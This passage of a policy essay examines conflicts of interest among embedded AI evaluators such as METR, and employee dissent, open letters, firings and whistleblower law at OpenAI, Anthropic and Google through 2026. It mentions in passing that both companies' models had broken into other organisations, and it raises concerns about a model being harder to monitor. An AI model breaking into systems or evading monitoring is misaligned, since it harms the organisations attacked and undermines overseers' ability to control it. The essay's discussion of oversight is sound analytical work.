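Gyges is more worried about METR's friendships with people at AI companies than about fees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold are some evidence that its staff can still disagree with their friends.

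Good experimental evidence exists on how to make auditors more honest, although it comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.

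AI companies could copy most of this. Each would pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control would choose the evaluators and occasionally send a second team to repeat the work. Repeating it would be harder than in Gujarat, because there is a standard procedure for measuring smoke but not for judging whether a model is deceptive. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

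Expertise is scarce, which makes independence harder to achieve. Six evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would come to 36 people, and a second team at each would bring the total to 72. Filling even 72 positions would be hard because the people who best understand how frontier models go wrong have mostly worked at these companies, live among their staff, or could earn far more by joining them. Any strict rule against such ties would exclude many of the best candidates.

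Money for training would help over a few years. In the meantime, not every evaluator has to be an expert on frontier models. Someone who has investigated air crashes or bank fraud can check whether a company followed its own procedures, while a smaller group of specialists studies the models. AI can also do some of the searching, and would have to if there were hundreds of millions of transcripts, but an evaluator who uses Claude to search Anthropic's records is trusting the model she is there to inspect.

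Even a well-staffed team can be ignored. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Before a company releases a model, its board could be required to answer the evaluators' main objections in writing and publish the answer. This would help prevent the findings from being ignored, without giving six outsiders a veto over a product worth billions. It would also stop directors from claiming ignorance if the model later caused the harm the evaluators had warned about.

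## What can employees do when they disagree, and does it work?

Employees who think their company is making a mistake can argue internally, post in public, sign an open letter, refuse the work, resign or go to the authorities. Staff usually notice problems first, so evaluators inside a company learn a good deal from them.

### Arguing inside the company and in public

Outsiders rarely hear about internal arguments that succeed, so most of the documented cases ended badly. In early 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. According to KFGO, OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". As in the dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo, the two sides give incompatible explanations, and nobody has published documents that would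 settle the matter.

Posting in public is riskier, though companies tolerate more of it from top AI researchers than from most employees. These researchers can criticise rivals and debate the AI race on X under company policies that Curi describes as largely freewheeling. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam tested that tolerance in October 2025, when he criticised the subpoenas the company had sent to several of its nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project and Encode. He wrote that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas anyway.

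Achiam kept his job at the time. Tech Brew (2026) reported that four months later, OpenAI dissolved his seven-person team and he became the company's "chief futurist". He said the team's research was wrapping up. He signed the July 2026 letter as an OpenAI employee and had left by August. This doesn't show that OpenAI punished him, but an employee considering a similar post might still wonder whether it did.

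### Open letters and refusals to work

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that they asked their leaders to keep refusing to allow the same two uses.

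The signatories argued that officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this tactic would work only while nobody knew where the others stood. They were describing an assurance game, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too.

The signatories' call for a joint refusal did not keep the companies together. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Sam Altman said OpenAI's contract respected both of the limits the signatories wanted. Dario Amodei, in a leaked memo to his staff, called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater". If Altman is right, the signatories got their limits without the joint refusal. Outsiders can't easily check,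 because they don't see how the military uses the models.

Google's employees had more success in 2018. Thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later.

According to Bloomberg, nine Google engineers went further than signing that year and refused to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. They were influential and acted together, which made them hard to replace. An employee who refuses alone takes a much greater risk, because a US employer can usually fire someone for declining lawful work.

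### Resignation and the "Right to Warn"

Threatening to resign worked best in November 2023, when about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. He was back within days. But these employees were supporting their chief executive, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the value of their shares depended on the company surviving. No letter about safety has had comparable support.

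Employees who resign can speak more freely but lose any say in what the company does next. In February 2026 a researcher left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to the manipulation of users. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. The same week Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to 10News, he wrote that it had become hard to ensure that the organisation's principles guided its actions. The remark is worrying from someone in his job but gives outsiders little to investigate. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September got far more attention, partly because colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

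Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million. After Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

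California law already limited such agreements, but mainly where they stopped people from discussing unlawful conduct. A former employee who calls a company's research reckless may not be alleging that it broke any law.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 withheld their names, according to The Hill. They asked companies to do four things:

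- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support "a culture of open criticism"
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for accusing OpenAI of recklessness while offering few details. The signatories could fairly answer that the confidentiality agreements they were protesting kept them from saying more, but readers still had to take their word for the danger.

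That August, Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

The letter's most useful argument was that ordinary whistleblower rules protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

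### Going to the authorities

Employees have a better chance of changing something if they report their concerns to an authority with power over the company. In April 2025, a group that included at least nine former OpenAI employees asked California's attorney general to stop the company's nonprofit from losing control of the business. Less than two weeks earlier, twelve former employees had asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as Fortune reported.

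In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Other people had objected too, so the former employees don't deserve all the credit. But the attorneys general, unlike the readers of an open letter, could block the restructuring. The former employees also risked less by objecting, because they had already left their jobs.

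Employees can also report a company to the authorities, but the public may never learn what came of the report. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

### What the law protects now

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly filled the gap that the "Right to Warn" letter identified. It protects certain employees who report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It sets the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as the Illinois law does.

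The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but not proof. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the report contributed to a company's decision to punish the employee, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, as in Illinois.

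This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors and probably many of the engineers who train the models.

Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a manager. That law became more useful once SB 53 required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A salesperson who learns that the company skipped a test its framework requires can now report that as a violation of law. But if the framework never mentioned the test, the salesperson may have no protection, however dangerous the model is. The general law also protects people who refuse to take part in illegal activity. It would protect an engineer who refused to help with a release that violates the framework, but not one who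 refused to work on a lawful weapons project.

| What the employee reveals | To whom | Which employees in California have protection |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Attorney general, federal authority, manager or internal investigator | Those who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| A violation of SB 53, such as ignoring the safety framework | Government or manager | All |
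| Fraud against investors | Government, including the SEC, or manager | All |
| A smaller danger that breaks no law | Anyone | Usually none |
| Confidential information | A journalist, an outside evaluator or the public | Usually none |

Anthropic's staff gained a further protection when the company went public in November 2026. Federal law protects employees of public companies who tell a manager about suspected fraud against shareholders, and it also applies outside California. Such fraud could include a false claim about safety that mattered to investors.

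California also bars employers from punishing employees for political activity. This probably protects employees who sign a letter supporting a bill, as some did for SB 1047, as long as the letter reveals no secrets.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security even if no law had been broken. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to officials and managers but not leaks to the press. Steptoe's selective tracker of federal AI bills did not list the bill among enacted laws in August 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

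### The three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the attack.

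OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but gave no details. On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

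The former employees had replied the day before in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave an account of each case:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on talking to outsiders while the company was still writing them. He said separately that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
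- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning and catch bad behaviour. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

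All three denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which raised concerns that the model would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work. Balesni went further than the joint letter and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI's account and that of the three people it accused could both be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work they sincerely believe the company approved. OpenAI may also have evidence it can't publish without exposing the same secrets or its former employees' private affairs. But it made the accusation publicly and has given outsiders nothing to judge it by. An independent lawyer could review the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the details.

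The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, which joined the company's pilot for embedded evaluators in November. The second fear looks more justified, because the pilot gave much narrower access than Altman had promised. This doesn't show that the dismissals were a pretext, since OpenAI might have narrowed the access because it really believed that information had leaked.

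The case also shows a gap in SB 53. METR is a private nonprofit, not a government authority, so the law doesn't protect an employee who tells it more than the company allows. The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, cautious employees will probably tell evaluators less than they could.

### Did researchers change OpenAI's policy?

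The day after the dismissals became public, Curi reported that a small group of elite, nearly irreplaceable researchers had extraordinary influence at OpenAI and its rivals. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

Greg Brockman dropped his second super PAC donation after criticism from researchers. This is good evidence that such criticism can work, because no security incident or new law required him to change his mind. He may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity, but much of that publicity came from the researchers.

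Employees' influence on legislation is harder to establish. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it supported the Illinois bill with outside audits. The Hugging Face disclosure and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter both came the following month, so neither explains that decision. A better explanation is that OpenAI expected regulation, since the bill had overwhelming support and the company had little to gain by opposing it. Some researchers say they argued for a friendlier attitude to state laws. They may have helped, but the evidence available to outsiders is mainly the researchers' own accounts.

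OpenAI supported California's auditing bill late, after both the attack and the letter. Public hostility to AI was also growing by then, and Curi's sources said executives had adapted to it. Any of these could have influenced the company, and the timing doesn't show which did.

The company says its policy follows what it sees in its technology, but differences in leadership, business interests or staff must matter as well. Otherwise, companies with similar models should reach similar positions. In August, OpenAI opposed the outside risk reviews in Massachusetts while Anthropic supported them, although both had recently discovered that their models had broken into other organisations.

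Anthropic's researchers reportedly complicated the company's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. But Amodei had himself refused the Pentagon's terms, so it is hard to tell how much difference the researchers made.

Researchers therefore seem able to embarrass a company into reversing a particular decision. There is much less evidence that they can set its policy, and OpenAI's Pentagon deal shows that executives can go ahead despite a large protest. Companies may also tolerate more dissent from hard-to-replace employees whose departure would delay the next model than from those whose job is to look for reasons to delay it.

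### How many employees do the dissenters speak for?

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a rare case where the number of signatories can be compared with the number of staff. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 staff, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated that month. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, though Mentat is a less established source.

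| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on 28 July | 330 | 533 |
| Approximate staff | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Share who signed | 330 ÷ 4,500 = 7.3% | 533 ÷ 5,000 = 10.7% |

The OpenAI figure could be too low or too high. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of its employees eventually signed, which would raise the share to 8.8%. But OpenAI's headcount was already put at 4,500 in March, when it reportedly planned to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). If it had 6,000 by late July, the original 330 signatures would be 5.5%. Andrew Trask's rough estimate from LinkedIn was 3.3%. Percentages of all staff would mean little for Google and Meta, because most of their employees don't work on frontier AI.

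Even the exact percentage of employees who signed the letter would not show how many agreed with its call for the option of slowing down. If 30% of OpenAI's 4,500 employees (1,350 people) agreed and one in four of them signed, the letter would have about 338 signatures. It would have the same number if only 10% (450 people) agreed and three in four of them signed.

Several biases affect who signs, some raising the number of signatures and others lowering it. Endorsement by executives probably raised it here. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was among the first to sign, Amodei signed too, and OpenAI had helped with the wording. An employee could sign to please the boss, which was hardly a motive for signing the military letter or, at OpenAI, the one supporting SB 1047.

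Fear keeps some employees from signing open letters and leads others to sign anonymously. Of the 1,134 people who had signed the July letter by the first evening, 267 (24%) were anonymous, even though their leaders approved of it. Six of the 13 signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, which criticised the companies, were anonymous (46%). That group is too small for the percentage to mean much, but a higher share is what one would expect. If fewer people sign the next letter after the October dismissals, the reason could be that employees are more frightened, not that they are less worried about AI.

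Some of the most worried employees resign, which removes them from the count. Coxon is on the July list as an Anthropic employee, but he has since resigned and could not sign a staff letter today. People who think nobody should build such systems are also unlikely to take a job at these companies. But Anthropic attracts people who care about safety, which may help explain its higher share.

Employees' shares give them a reason to keep quiet, since a slowdown or a scandal could lower the shares' value. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that going public could let some of the company's employees sell their shares. Those who have sold enough to be financially secure can take more risks, so Anthropic's employees may disagree more openly in the next few years even if their views stay the same.

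A random, anonymous survey would measure disagreement much better. If an outside organisation surveyed 400 randomly chosen employees and all of them answered, the result would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Anthropic already surveys its staff about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic and OpenAI could let outsiders ask employees whether they think their company is moving too fast and whether they would feel safe saying so.
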